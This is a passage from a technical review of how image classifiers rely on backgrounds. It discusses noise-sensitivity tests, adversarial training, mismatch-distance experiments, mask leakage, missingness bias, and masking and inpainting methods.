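The 0.878 figure may overstate how well the fragility score picks out sensitive pairs. By the study's definitions, the two scores are identical for pairs with a negligible final difference, so they should have performed equally well on those pairs. The gap in their performance suggests that the comparison also included other pairs, whose fragility is zero by definition. The test also used corrupted backgrounds, not scenes from other classes. To show that the shortcut works, a study would need to compare fragility scores with the results of a full search on the same objects.

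## Changing the noise, the mismatch and the object's size by degrees

Most of the experiments so far compare two conditions, such as a matching and a mismatched background. A graded experiment changes one quantity in several steps and measures accuracy at each. The curve shows whether accuracy falls steadily or only past some point, and whether the more accurate of two networks stays ahead at every step.

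Plotting errors against the degree of mismatch also helps to rule out side effects. If rough pasted edges caused all the errors on mismatched backgrounds, a slightly mismatched background would cause as many errors as a severely mismatched one, because the edges are the same in both. If errors increase with the mismatch, their cause must also vary with the mismatch. That cause could still be a side effect, such as smaller objects in the pictures with the most mismatched backgrounds, so researchers need to check what else changed along the scale.

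### Noise on the object or on the background

In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022), Moayeri, Pope and colleagues kept both the object and the background and added random noise to one or the other. They needed accurate outlines for this, so they built RIVAL10, a dataset of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes: bird, car, cat, deer, dog, equine, frog, plane, ship and truck. Crowd workers drew a segmentation mask for each object and separate masks for any of 18 attributes it had, such as wheels or a beak. RIVAL10 is also the source of the "typical" classes in the Hard ImageNet comparison.

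Let $x$ be an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, and $m$ a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The noise $n$ is a separate random number for every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The two noisy versions are

$$\tilde{x}_{\text{fg}} = \text{clip}(x + n \odot m), \qquad \tilde{x}_{\text{bg}} = \text{clip}(x + n \odot (1 - m)),$$

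where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and "clip" moves any value outside the range back to 0 or 1. The researchers used seven noise levels, with $\sigma$ from 12% to 82% of the brightness range, and ten random draws per level for each of about 5,000 test images. They retrained only the last layer of each network to choose among the ten classes. All the networks scored above 90% without noise.

With $a_{\text{fg}}$ and $a_{\text{bg}}$ for the accuracies under noise on the object and on the background, and $\bar{a}$ for their average, relative foreground sensitivity is

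$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})}.$$

The numerator is positive if noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. The denominator is the largest possible gap between the two accuracies, given their average $\bar{a}$. Each accuracy lies half the gap from $\bar{a}$ and must stay between 0 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed $2(1-\bar{a})$ or $2\bar{a}$. Without this correction, a network that tolerates noise well would seem insensitive to where the noise is, simply because it makes few errors.

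A network that scores 90% with a noisy background and 70% with a noisy object has an average of 80%, so the largest possible gap is 40 points and RFS is $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$. A network that scores 60% and 40% also has a 20-point gap, but its average of 50% allows a gap of up to 100 points, so its RFS is only 0.2. A drawback of dividing by the largest possible gap is that it magnifies small differences when both scores are near 100%. Scores of 98% and 96%, for example, give an RFS of 0.33.

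Most networks lost more accuracy from noise on the object than from noise on the background. ResNets with adversarial training had the lowest RFS, well below that of ordinary ResNets. SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture, had the next lowest. Ships had low foreground sensitivity across models, and maps of the influential pixels often highlighted water and coastline.

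As the noise increased, RFS rose for vision transformers but stayed roughly level for ResNets. At low noise, transformers sometimes had the lower RFS, so a test at a single noise level could have ranked either kind of model higher. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers can pay less attention to a region when it is badly corrupted.

### Why adversarial training can favour the background

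The RIVAL10 result suggests that adversarial training makes networks rely less on the object. In this training, an algorithm searches for the small change to each training picture that most increases the network's loss, and the network then trains on the altered picture. A common view was that networks are vulnerable to such changes because they rely on irrelevant cues, which suggested that the training would make them rely more on the object.

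Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022), explain it with a simple model that predicts a number $Y$ as a weighted sum of features $X$, with weights $\theta$. Only some of the features determine $Y$. The others are merely correlated with it, as a lake is with a tench. An attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the features, and its size, measured by a norm $p$, cannot exceed $\epsilon$. The worst error the attacker can cause is

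$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \left(Y - \langle X+\delta,\, \theta\rangle\right)^2 = \left(\left|Y - \langle X, \theta\rangle\right| + \epsilon\|\theta\|_q\right)^2, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p}+\tfrac{1}{q}=1.$$

Training against this attacker therefore amounts to adding a penalty on the size of the weights, and the type of attack determines how the penalty measures size.

Suppose a feature of the fish and a feature of the lake carry exactly the same information. An $\ell_2$ attack limits the total squared change across all features, so the penalty depends on the square root of the sum of squared weights. With a weight of 1 on the fish alone, that square root is 1. Putting half the weight on each feature gives the same prediction but lowers it to $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2}$, or 0.71. The model is safer using both features because the attacker has to split a limited change between them.

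An $\ell_\infty$ attack instead lets the attacker change every feature by up to $\epsilon$, without dividing a budget among them. The penalty then depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases, so using the lake feature doesn't reduce the penalty. But if the lake feature's values are twice as large, a weight of 0.5 on the lake alone gives the same prediction with half the penalty.

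In the follow-up, Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten trained against $\ell_2$ attacks and ten against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with two ordinary ones. On ImageNet-9, nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks had a larger BG-gap than the ordinary networks, but only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks did, which is too few to suggest an effect. Adversarial training lowers accuracy in general, so the researchers also expressed the gap as a share of the accuracy on matching backgrounds. This share was 18.9% for the ResNet-50 trained against the strongest $\ell_2$ attack and 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

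On Waterbirds, all ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks lost more accuracy than the ordinary network of the same design when a bird appeared on the wrong background. These results are not independent, because the networks share two designs and two baselines. But the gaps on both datasets grew almost steadily with the strength of the attack used in training, as one would expect if the training caused them. In the earlier RIVAL10 study, attack strength made little difference to RFS.

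Photographs of household objects in unusual settings gave a similar result. Adversarially trained networks did worse on these pictures than expected from their lower ImageNet accuracy, but this extra drop did not appear on ImageNet pictures with blur or noise over the whole image. This is weaker evidence about backgrounds, because the household photographs also show objects from odd angles.

The theory also implies that a misleading cue can protect a network from attack. In an experiment that supported this, researchers tinted most training pictures from five classes red and most from the other five green. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the better the network withstood attacks on test pictures with the same link between tint and class.

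### Sensitivity to noise is not the same as reliance

Noise tests may not measure how much a network relies on the background. A lake is still recognisable under light noise, so a network that answers "tench" because of a large expanse of blue-green may give the same answer and appear not to need the background. Conversely, a network that ignores scenery may still misclassify the image because the speckles resemble a texture it associates with some class. Moayeri and colleagues themselves describe the loss of accuracy under noise as a proxy for sensitivity.

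The objection is strongest at the lowest noise levels. At the highest, little of the scene can remain visible, though the noise is also strangest there. The objection is weaker for adversarial training than for the other comparisons, because the ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds tests use no noise, and adversarially trained ResNets were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when the RIVAL10 researchers coloured the whole background grey. The evidence for differences between types of transformer, such as DeiT's lower RFS compared with ViT's, comes mainly from noise tests.

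### Measuring the distance between object and background

The ImageNet-9 results suggested that some mismatched pairings of object and background are worse than others. Bersch and colleagues measured this directly by pasting objects into their object-free scenes and increasing the distance between the object's class and the class the scene came from.

They used the distances behind their similarity ranking of ImageNet's classes. These come from the last layer of trained classifiers, which holds a list of weights $u_i$ for each class $i$. Two classes with similar weights respond to similar features. The distance between them is

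$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|},$$

which is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The researchers computed these distances for ten classifiers, put them on a common scale and averaged them. For a lake that once held a tench, they could then rank every other class from the nearest to "tench" to the farthest.

They used 260 scenes, ten from each of 26 groups such as rivers, roads and tables, and pasted in up to four objects from each of 918 classes. This made 953,862 pictures. The program chose each object's position and size at random, without accounting for distance.

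Accuracy fell with distance for all 35 models. From the 25 nearest ranks to the 25 farthest, it fell by 9 to 19 percentage points, with an average of 14.5. Damage from pasting should not contribute to this fall, as long as it is the same at every distance.

### Checking what else changed with distance

To test that condition, the researchers measured 18 properties of the pictures, including the object's position, size and outline. None correlated with distance more strongly than 0.027. Bounding box size had the largest estimated contribution to the fall, 0.4 of the 14.5 points.

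They then used regression to see how much of the slope would remain after accounting for other differences.

| Differences accounted for | Share of the original slope remaining |
|---|---|
| Position and size | 105.5% |
| Also the difficulty of each background | 104.4% |
| Also the difficulty of each cut-out object | 66.5% |

The drop in the last row means that cut-outs hard to recognise on any background tended to appear at larger distances. Comparing each cut-out only with itself removes this imbalance and leaves a fall of 9.9 points, a better estimate of the effect of distance than 14.5. When the researchers instead measured difficulty by accuracy on plain backgrounds, 87.1% of the slope remained. That correction is probably less complete, because three plain backgrounds measure an object's difficulty only roughly.

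The object's edges did not explain the fall either. In a separate sample of 30,000 pictures, the researchers measured how sharply brightness and colour changed at the object's boundary. Including these measurements changed the slope only from −0.585 to −0.583 points per 100 ranks. They could not rule out that how well particular objects and scenes match visually, for instance in lighting or viewpoint, is correlated with distance.

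### Backgrounds that favour distant objects

The trend was the opposite of the average in 76 of the 260 scenes, where the models tended to recognise distant objects more often than near ones. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between distance and accuracy for each scene over 20 groups of pictures. It was positive for these 76 scenes and negative or zero for the other 184.

A correlation measures how consistent a trend is, not how large, and some weak correlations will arise by chance. But 25 scenes had correlations above 0.5, whereas chance alone would produce about three among 260 if the groups were independent. So at least some of the reversals are probably real.

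Most scenes with a strong fall showed nature, while reversals were more common in human settings such as streets and rooms. Bersch and colleagues hypothesize that natural scenes look more alike and so create firmer expectations about which objects belong there, whereas a table can hold almost anything. They did not test which objects people would find plausible in each scene.

### Is the measure of distance circular?

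Eight of the ten classifiers used to calculate the distances were also among the 35 tested models, so the fall in accuracy might reflect only how those classifiers arrange the classes. However, accuracy also fell by 13.3 points for 21 models from unrelated families, compared with 15.4 points for these eight. For seven of the eight, accuracy fell on average only 0.3 points more with distances from the model's own weights than with distances from other classifiers. The exception was ResNet-101, whose accuracy fell by 24.3 points with its own distances. Those distances also gave a fall of 20.5 points for the other 34 models.

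The researchers also took three networks trained on unlabelled images (DINOv1, DINOv2 and MAE), trained a new last layer for each, and calculated distances from that layer's weights. For comparison, they used DINOv2 to measure how alike the pictures of two classes look.

| Source of the distances | Change in accuracy from nearest to farthest |
|---|---|
| Weights of the ten classifiers | −14.5 points |
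| New last layer on DINOv1 | −8.1 points |
| New last layer on DINOv2 | −10.2 points |
| New last layer on MAE | −12.5 points |
| Closest resemblance between pictures | +2.2 points |

Accuracy also did not fall steadily with two other measures, one based on the meanings of class names and the other on the number of steps between classes in WordNet. It dropped and then recovered.

These checks show that the effect does not depend on testing a model with its own weights. But every measure that produced a steady fall came from a layer trained to tell the ImageNet classes apart, so the result does not hold for "semantic distance" in the everyday sense. A simple account of the last layer would predict this. If the lake still produces features that raise the score for "tench", those features will also raise the scores of classes with similar weights, making the model more likely to classify an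 object from one of those classes correctly. It is unknown whether people would judge the distant pairings to be more mismatched.

### Object evidence that does not reach the answer

Bersch and colleagues then checked whether ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, had missed the object when it gave a wrong answer. For 75,000 of the composite pictures, they applied the network's last layer to each of the 196 patch tokens separately, which shows what class the network would return from that token alone.

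The network classified 57.2% of the images correctly. In another 14.1%, at least 20 patches indicated the correct object but the final answer was wrong. These cases, which the researchers call "found but lost", make up about a third of the network's errors. In 98.7% of them, the correct class was among the network's five highest-ranked answers, usually in second place. It was among the top five in only 37% of the other errors.

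These cases seem to go wrong in the final layer, where the patches moved further towards the object's class while the class token, from which the network computes its answer, moved away from it. But the class token can't be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appeared in a transformer that averages its patches instead of using a class token.

The location of this evidence is less clear than the patch count suggests. The pasted objects cover an average of about a tenth of the picture, or roughly 20 patches, but about 54 patches indicated the object in the found-but-lost cases and about 142 did in clear successes. Most of those patches must lie outside the object, so by this stage the network has spread information about it across the picture. This fits Wang and Lu's finding that information from a cue reaches other parts of a network well before the final layers.

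To test whether the lost answers could be recovered, the researchers swapped the top two classes when their scores were close, their weights were dissimilar, and the patches indicating the runner-up formed a tighter cluster. The rule corrected 4,705 wrong answers and made 456 right ones wrong, a net gain of 5.7 percentage points. This figure is probably too high because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same pictures. The rule gained between 0.9 and 1.9 points when applied unchanged to four other transformers.

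Lost evidence also explains little of the drop in accuracy as the mismatch grew, because in most of the additional errors, few or no patches indicated the object.

### Smaller objects, and objects in the corner

An object's size and position determine how much its surroundings interfere with recognising it. *Corner Cases* cuts out the contents of each object's bounding box and fills the hole by inpainting. It resizes the cut-out to a square of 56, 84 or 112 pixels and pastes it into the centre or top right corner of a picture 224 pixels wide. The background is either the object's own, inpainted, or a random one. The table gives top-1 accuracy over the thousand ImageNet classes.

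| Network | Object's share of picture | Centre, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, own background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 1/4 | 79.8% | 67.4% | 76.5% | 60.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 9/64 | 74.4% | 50.8% | 70.1% | 46.5% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 1/16 | 59.6% | 20.2% | 50.1% | 15.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 1/4 | 72.4% | 55.9% | 70.2% | 55.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 9/64 | 62.2% | 23.4% | 56.8% | 24.2% |
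| ResNet-50 | 1/16 | 45.8% | 11.8% | 36.7% | 6.8% |

Shrinking an object removes detail and leaves more background visible, but testing objects on their own backgrounds lets us separate the two effects. When the centred object shrank from the largest size to the smallest, ConvNeXt's accuracy fell by 20 points on the object's own background and 47 on a random one, so the gap between the two grew from 12 points to 39. For ResNet-50, the gap grew from 17 points to 39 and then fell slightly to 34, probably because accuracy on random backgrounds was already so low. Moving the object to the corner had a smaller effect, between 3 and 10 points for ConvNeXt.

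The smallest objects still contained enough detail for recognition. A ResNet-50 retrained on equal numbers of pictures of every type recognised 54.6% of them in the centre of random backgrounds and 62.3% on their own. Most of the original drop in accuracy must therefore have come from what the network had learned to use rather than from missing pixels.

Standard data augmentation did not produce the same benefit. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern combination of augmentations, including CutMix, was four points more accurate on ordinary ImageNet than one trained without them, but less accurate at every object size when the object was placed in the corner of a random background.

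A bounding box also includes some of the original background, so images with a random background still contain part of the original one. In a repeat with segmentation masks, both networks in the table were less accurate in every condition, which the researchers attribute to poor masks for small, thin objects. That is probably not the only reason. With the largest objects in the centre, ConvNeXt's accuracy fell by 12 points on the object's own background when masks replaced boxes, but by 25 on a random one. A bad mask should do similar damage in both cases, so the larger drop on random backgrounds suggests that the strip of original background inside the box had been helping ConvNeXt. It may not help every network, because two others in the study, CoAtNet and Hiera, lost about as much accuracy on one background as on the other in the same comparison.

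Accuracy also depends on how strongly the background suggests another class. The researchers used ConvNeXt-Base to find ten classes, including snorkel, bobsled and volleyball, that it often recognised after the object was removed. They then pasted nine dog breeds and a box turtle onto these backgrounds. With the largest objects in the centre, ConvNeXt's accuracy fell from 83.2% on the original backgrounds to 45.4%. With the smallest objects in the corner, it fell from 38.6% to 1.0%, and ResNet-50 classified no pictures correctly. The researchers chose these pairings to be close to the worst case, so the figures don't indicate how often such failures occur.

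### Grading the quality of the composite

*ImageNet-BG* grades how well the cut-out objects transfer to a new background, but it has no scale of mismatch. People rated each class for detail, cropping, size and distinctiveness, then gave it one of five overall grades from "bad" to "very good". The supplement reports how many percentage points of accuracy networks lost compared with the unaltered photographs. "Real" backgrounds are photographs of places and textures, and "abstract" ones are plain black, plain white or random noise.

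| Network | All classes, abstract | All classes, real | "Very good" classes, abstract | "Very good" classes, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 20.2 | 25.4 | 14.3 | 22.4 |
| MobileNet V3 | 14.9 | 24.3 | 8.2 | 19.0 |
| ViT-L | 11.4 | 18.0 | 6.2 | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 11.1 | 14.2 | 6.1 | 9.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 5.3 | 9.5 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

The 6.4% decline for ConvNeXt-L mentioned earlier appears to cover only the classes rated "good" or "very good". On real backgrounds, the model lost 9.5 points over all classes and 4.9 points over the best-rated ones, so the choice of classes alone can nearly double the loss.

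Bad cut-outs may not explain all of the difference, because excluding the classes with low grades removes both damaged objects and the objects that depend most on their surroundings. Many of these classes are things that people wear or use, such as seat belts, neck braces and maypoles. Average accuracy on maypoles fell from 98.4% to 10.2% on real backgrounds, and on volleyballs from 93.8% to 19.2%. Even a perfect cut-out of a maypole shows only a decorated pole, without the dancers around it.

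Comparing real with abstract backgrounds avoids some of this difficulty, because the same cut-outs appear on both. The loss on real scenes exceeded the loss on abstract ones by 4.2 points over all classes and 3.3 over the best-rated classes for ConvNeXt-L, and by 3.1 and 3.2 points for ResNet-152. The quality of the composite strongly affects the total loss but has little effect on the extra loss from a real, competing scene, except in AlexNet, where the extra loss rose from 5.2 points over all classes to 8.1 over the best-rated ones.

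Some objects were easier to recognise when moved from their original photographs to other real backgrounds. Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 80.1% for loudspeakers and from 71.4% to 83.0% for tractors. One likely reason is that the original photographs also contain other objects from ImageNet's list, which a model might label instead, and cutting out the loudspeaker leaves them behind with the background.

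## How the mask and the fill change the result

To remove an object, a researcher has to decide which pixels to take out and what to put in their place, and both decisions can change the result a great deal. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on IN-9L, the larger ImageNet-9 training set. It classified 34.0% of the test pictures correctly when a black box covered the object, 43.6% when tiled background filled the same box, and 55.8% when the black area followed the object's outline. By comparison, the five network designs trained on that set differed by only about four points on tiled backgrounds.

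### Errors in both directions

Both the mask and the fill can make the background look more informative than it is. In a photo of an angler holding a tench, the mask may miss a fin, and the network may recognise the tench from it. Even an accurate mask leaves a fish-shaped hole, and the network may recognise the outline. An inpainting program may fill the hole with another fish, or with something similar that points to the same class.

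Other errors lower the score. An unfamiliar fill may lead a network to predict an unrelated label, and a bounding box also removes real background, such as the fingers of an angler holding a fish.

Which of these errors is larger depends on how the network was trained. If it was trained on pictures with black holes, the fill is familiar, but the network may also have learned which holes go with which classes. For a network trained on ordinary photographs, the unfamiliar fill is usually the bigger problem, though it may still recognise a fish-shaped hole because it has learned the shape of a fish. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so a plausible average doesn't show that the test was free of them.

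### Class information in the hole

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) analyses mask leakage mathematically. Attribution methods score the pixels of an image by their importance to a network's answer. To test such a method, researchers often remove the pixels with the highest scores, retrain the network and measure how far its accuracy falls. The same analysis applies when the removed pixels make up an object.

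Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $X'$ the picture after filling. The entropy $H(C)$ is the uncertainty about the class, measured in bits, and is one bit for two equally likely classes. The mutual information $I(C;X') = H(C) - H(C \mid X')$ is the amount by which seeing the picture reduces that uncertainty. The chain rule splits the information in the picture and mask together, and one can apply it in either order:

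$$I(C;X',M) = I(C;M) + I(C;X' \mid M) = I(C;X') + I(C;M \mid X').$$

Rearranging gives

$$I(C;X') = \underbrace{I(C;X' \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C;M \mid X')}_{\text{mitigator}}.$$

The left side is the class information available to a classifier from the filled picture. Feature information is what the picture adds once the mask is known, and mask information is what the mask reveals by itself. The mitigator is the part of the mask information that the filled picture does not reveal. If the hole is plainly visible, the mask can be recovered from the picture, so the mitigator is zero and all the mask information counts towards the result.

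Rong and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the class is the side of the picture the object is on. If the two classes are equally common and every object stands in front of the same blank wall, the background contains no class information.

| Hole after filling | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Information in the picture | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
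| Always visible | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 100% |
| Visible in a random half of the pictures | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 75% |
| Never visible | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% |

With a black fill, a retrained network could classify every picture correctly from the position of the hole. In general, though, the amount of information about the class does not always determine the best possible accuracy. In a task with two equally common classes, half a bit of information is consistent with a best accuracy anywhere between 75% and 89%.

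Subtracting the mask information doesn't show how much the background contributes. Suppose the objects on the left now stand by a lake and those on the right in a street. Feature information is still zero, because the scene adds nothing once the mask is known, yet the backgrounds alone would identify every class. Training a second network on the masks alone is still useful. If the holes are visible and the network trained on backgrounds clearly beats the one trained on masks, the backgrounds must contain additional information. If the two score the same, the backgrounds could contain a lot of class information or none.

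Rong and colleagues ran this mask-only test on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. A ResNet-18 that received only black-and-white masks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% on the full pictures. This is probably an extreme case, because their masks came from a network that had seen the object, and the selected pixels can reveal more than its outline. The black boxes Zhu and colleagues used on ImageNet show only the object's position and size.

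To hide the holes better, the researchers estimated each missing pixel from its eight neighbours, weighting each of the four direct neighbours 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. Where neighbours were also missing, they solved the linked equations together, then added a little noise. A small network trained to find the filled pixels located them almost perfectly when they all had the same colour, but made many more mistakes with this fill. The method suits scattered pixels better than whole objects, because it fills a large hole with a smooth patch that would still have the shape of the fish.

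### Leakage in ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues estimated leakage in their dataset using two networks that could not have learned much about backgrounds. One had trained on objects on black backgrounds and the other on Mixed-Rand, where the background is random.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on backgrounds with black boxes | Accuracy on backgrounds with tiled boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Objects on black | 23.6% | 22.6% |
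| Mixed-Rand | 15.3% | 14.6% |
| None (guessing) | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The researchers attribute the above-chance scores to the size of the box, because an object's size correlates with its class. A network can easily learn object sizes on plain black, but judging them is harder on a busy background.

Box size may not explain the whole 23%. The network scored almost as well on tiled boxes, which are much harder to see than black ones. Its rough training cut-outs probably also included some background. On the other hand, neither network had trained on pictures with holes, and one trained on such pictures could probably extract more from them. Training a network on plain white pictures containing only the black boxes would be a more direct measurement.

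The researchers used the comparison between silhouettes and boxes to argue that more training data helps networks use an object's shape. They wrote that the IN-9L network did about 13 points better on silhouette holes than on black boxes, but their table gives 55.8% and 34.0%, a difference of 21.8 points. The 13-point figure may come from a different comparison in the same table, where the IN-9L network beat the network trained on the small set by 13.6 points on silhouette holes. They also described the small-set network's two scores as similar, although it scored 42.2% on silhouettes and 32.9% on boxes. The network trained on more data still benefited more from silhouettes, as they argued.

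However, the two kinds of hole differ in more than shape. A silhouette leaves the background in the corners of the box visible, and GrabCut may have left part of the object there too. The 21.8 points combine all of these effects.

The results from the network trained on silhouette holes are better evidence that shape matters. It scored 70.9% on pictures of the same kind, 42.5% on tiled boxes and 36.8% on black boxes. It was trained on black holes, so the colour should not have been a problem, yet it did worse on black boxes than on tiled ones, which have no black fill. A likely explanation is that it had learned to classify by the shape of the black area, and a rectangle led to the wrong class.

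### Fills the network has never seen

The fill can itself change a network's answer, most clearly in convolutional networks. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this missingness bias. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, they removed squares of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet validation pictures. When they blacked out half of the squares at random, a ResNet-50 often answered "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". Even with only a quarter of the picture black, the answers that changed had little to do with the original ones. The answers also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least important squares first, which suggests that the black squares themselves caused the changes.

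Filling the squares with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per picture, or a random colour for each pixel caused similar bias. Blurring the squares caused less, but blurring only partly removes an object, because the researchers could still roughly identify the class in pictures that they had blurred completely.

The numbers for scattered squares probably overstate the bias in background-only tests, because one large hole looks much less like a crossword than scattered squares do. Jain and colleagues found a smaller effect with very large squares. But they also ran a test closer to object removal. They covered the people in 21,634 COCO photographs, left other marked objects uncovered, and checked whether the networks' predictions for those other objects changed. The predictions changed more for a ResNet-50 than for ViT-S, a small vision transformer for which they removed the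 people in a different way. Missingness bias could plausibly explain the difference, but the two networks may also have relied on people as context to different degrees.

Token dropping removes part of an image from a transformer's input without a fill. After the network adds each patch's position to its token, the tokens for the removed region are deleted, and the remaining layers can process however many are left. With tokens dropped, ViT-S still spread its predictions almost evenly over the classes, and when a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. Blacking out pixels also did less damage to ViT-S than to ResNet-50, so part of the advantage comes from the transformer itself.

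Token dropping has its own problems. Jain and colleagues dropped every token whose patch overlapped the removed region, which also deleted a strip of background around the object. The remaining tokens keep their positions, so the gaps between them still form a coarse outline of the object. By the formula above, the mask information is still available, and a transformer trained on such gaps could learn to use it. Gaps can also cause errors when they are unfamiliar to the model. Hosseini and colleagues blamed unfamiliar input for the high hallucination rates of multimodal models after the object's tokens were dropped.

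### Retraining as a remedy

One remedy for an unfamiliar fill is to train the network on it. Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with half of the patches removed at random. The ResNet-50, a convolutional network, then kept its original answers far more often, so retraining corrected most of its bias. ViT-S, a transformer, behaved much as before and did not need the retraining.

Random holes have no connection with the class during training, so the network can get used to black squares without learning that certain holes mean "tench". Networks trained only on backgrounds with the object cut out, like those of Zhu and colleagues, also get used to the fill, but they can learn to predict the class from the holes. Training on these cutouts therefore replaces missingness bias with more mask leakage.

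The retrained network may also use backgrounds differently from the original, because training with half of the picture missing may teach it to rely less on any single region, including the object. This difference matters most when the aim is to test a classifier that people already use.

A less conspicuous fill may make retraining unnecessary. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods with and without retraining. When they removed the most important pixels first and filled them with a fixed colour, the two rankings correlated at only 0.15. With their interpolated fill, the correlation rose to 0.84. When they removed the least important pixels first, the same change of fill raised it from 0.09 to 0.94. These experiments ranked attribution methods by removing scattered pixels, so they do not show that background-only accuracy with and without retraining would agree as closely.

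### Masking a convolutional network at every layer

A convolutional network needs a complete grid of values, so a researcher can't delete part of its input. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) introduces layer masking, which approximates this deletion without retraining the network.

The method passes a mask $m$ through the network along with the picture, where 1 means visible and 0 means removed. Before each convolution, it sets the removed values to zero and then fills a narrow strip along the edge of the hole. Each empty cell $p$ beside a visible one gets the average of its visible neighbours,

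$$x_p = \frac{\sum_{q \in N(p)} m_q x_q}{\sum_{q \in N(p)} m_q},$$

where $N(p)$ is the surrounding block of three by three cells. The method repeats this step, moving inwards, until the strip is at least as wide as the layer's filter. Without the strip, the sudden change from picture to zero would strongly activate filters that detect edges.

The convolution then runs as usual. An output cell counts as visible if the filter covered at least one visible input cell; otherwise, it counts as removed. The next layer receives the output with this new mask and repeats the procedure. Near the end, the network averages its values over only the visible positions.

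Balasubramanian and Feizi compared this with black and grey fills by removing squares from ImageNet pictures in different orders. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy averaged over the range from nothing removed to everything removed.

| Method | Random squares | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 18.1% | 34.0% | 58.2% |
| Grey | 24.0% | 37.4% | 62.1% |
| Layer masking | 57.7% | 48.4% | 70.3% |

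With black or grey squares, random removal did more damage than removing the most important parts first. The important squares tend to be next to each other and form one hole, while random squares form a crossword-like pattern. With layer masking, removing the most important parts first did more damage, as one would expect if the network were using what remained of the picture.

Much of layer masking's improvement over an ordinary grey fill comes from the strip at the edge. Averaged over several ways of dividing the picture and removing parts of it, accuracy was 56.0% with layer masking, 45.0% when zeros replaced the strip, and 44.0% with the grey fill.

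Layer masking does not work best for every network. EfficientNet was trained on images with grey patches, and its accuracy on random squares averaged 66.1% with grey fill, 56.1% with layer masking and 25.2% with black fill. A test that uses a single fill colour can therefore favour networks trained with that colour.

### Separating shape from colour

Balasubramanian and Feizi also tested whether the shape of the hole helps a network identify the missing object. They covered the object with its exact segmentation mask. For comparison, they cut the mask into quarters and moved each one to the opposite corner of the picture. This broken mask covers the same area in the same colour, but no longer has the object's shape.

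Breaking the mask also exposes part of the object, so the difference between the two accuracies does not measure shape alone. The researchers therefore compared the difference across fills, since breaking the mask exposes the same amount of the object with each one. A smaller rise in accuracy after breaking the mask suggests that the intact shape had been helping. Accuracy rose most with layer masking, which they interpret as the least reliance on shape.

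This comparison isn't fully controlled, because a black fill can also reduce the rise by disrupting the network's predictions when the mask is broken. The scores with the intact mask are more convincing. Layer masking generally preserved the most accuracy in this ResNet-50, but it gave the lowest average accuracy when the mask covered exactly the object. Black and grey fills scored higher, probably in part because the network classified some images correctly from the shape of the hole.

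The fill biased the results in different directions for different classes. Obelisks are often grey and sunglasses black, so a grey or black hole can look like the missing object. The network then still predicts "sunglasses", and seems to rely on the surrounding face more than it does. A prairie grouse under a black mask becomes a bird-shaped black area, which the network often labelled "black grouse". Similarly, it labelled covered bee-eaters "kite" or "vulture". In these cases, the fill makes the test underestimate the background's contribution. An average over classes can hide both errors.

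Training with grey patches did not remove the effect of shape. A ResNet-50 trained this way tolerated grey holes well but still seemed to use the outline to identify sunglasses and megaliths. It had learned what sunglasses look like from ordinary photographs, and random patches in other pictures did not train it to ignore their shape.

### Inpainting and the jaguar test

Inpainting hides the colour and outline of the hole, but the new content can suggest the class. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog with its snout removed, where the most likely completion is another snout. Xiao and colleagues chose tiling for ImageNet-9 mainly because of this problem. They also noted that inpainting could be slow and inaccurate for large holes, which are common in ImageNet.

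Unless an inpainting program has memorised the photograph, it can use only the visible pixels and the mask, so it cannot add class information that these lack. But it can convert that information into a form that the classifier uses. For example, a classifier might ignore lakes but recognise fish. If the program fills the gap in a lake scene with a fish, the classifier outputs "tench", and the test counts this as using the background. Bersch and colleagues checked the filled pictures by eye, but a vague fish-like texture is harder to spot this way than a complete fish.

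*Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues, 2026) directly compared inpainting and a black fill. It tested methods that recognise individual jaguars in photographs from the Brazilian Pantanal. Each jaguar has a unique coat pattern, but a method might match photographs by their surroundings instead. The test set has 371 photographs, and the whole collection covers 31 animals.

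For each photograph, a method ranks the other 370 by similarity. The ranking's average precision is 1 if all the photographs of the same jaguar come first, and lower if photographs of other animals rank above any of them. The researchers averaged these scores over the photographs of each jaguar and then over the jaguars. Random ordering would score roughly 0.04.

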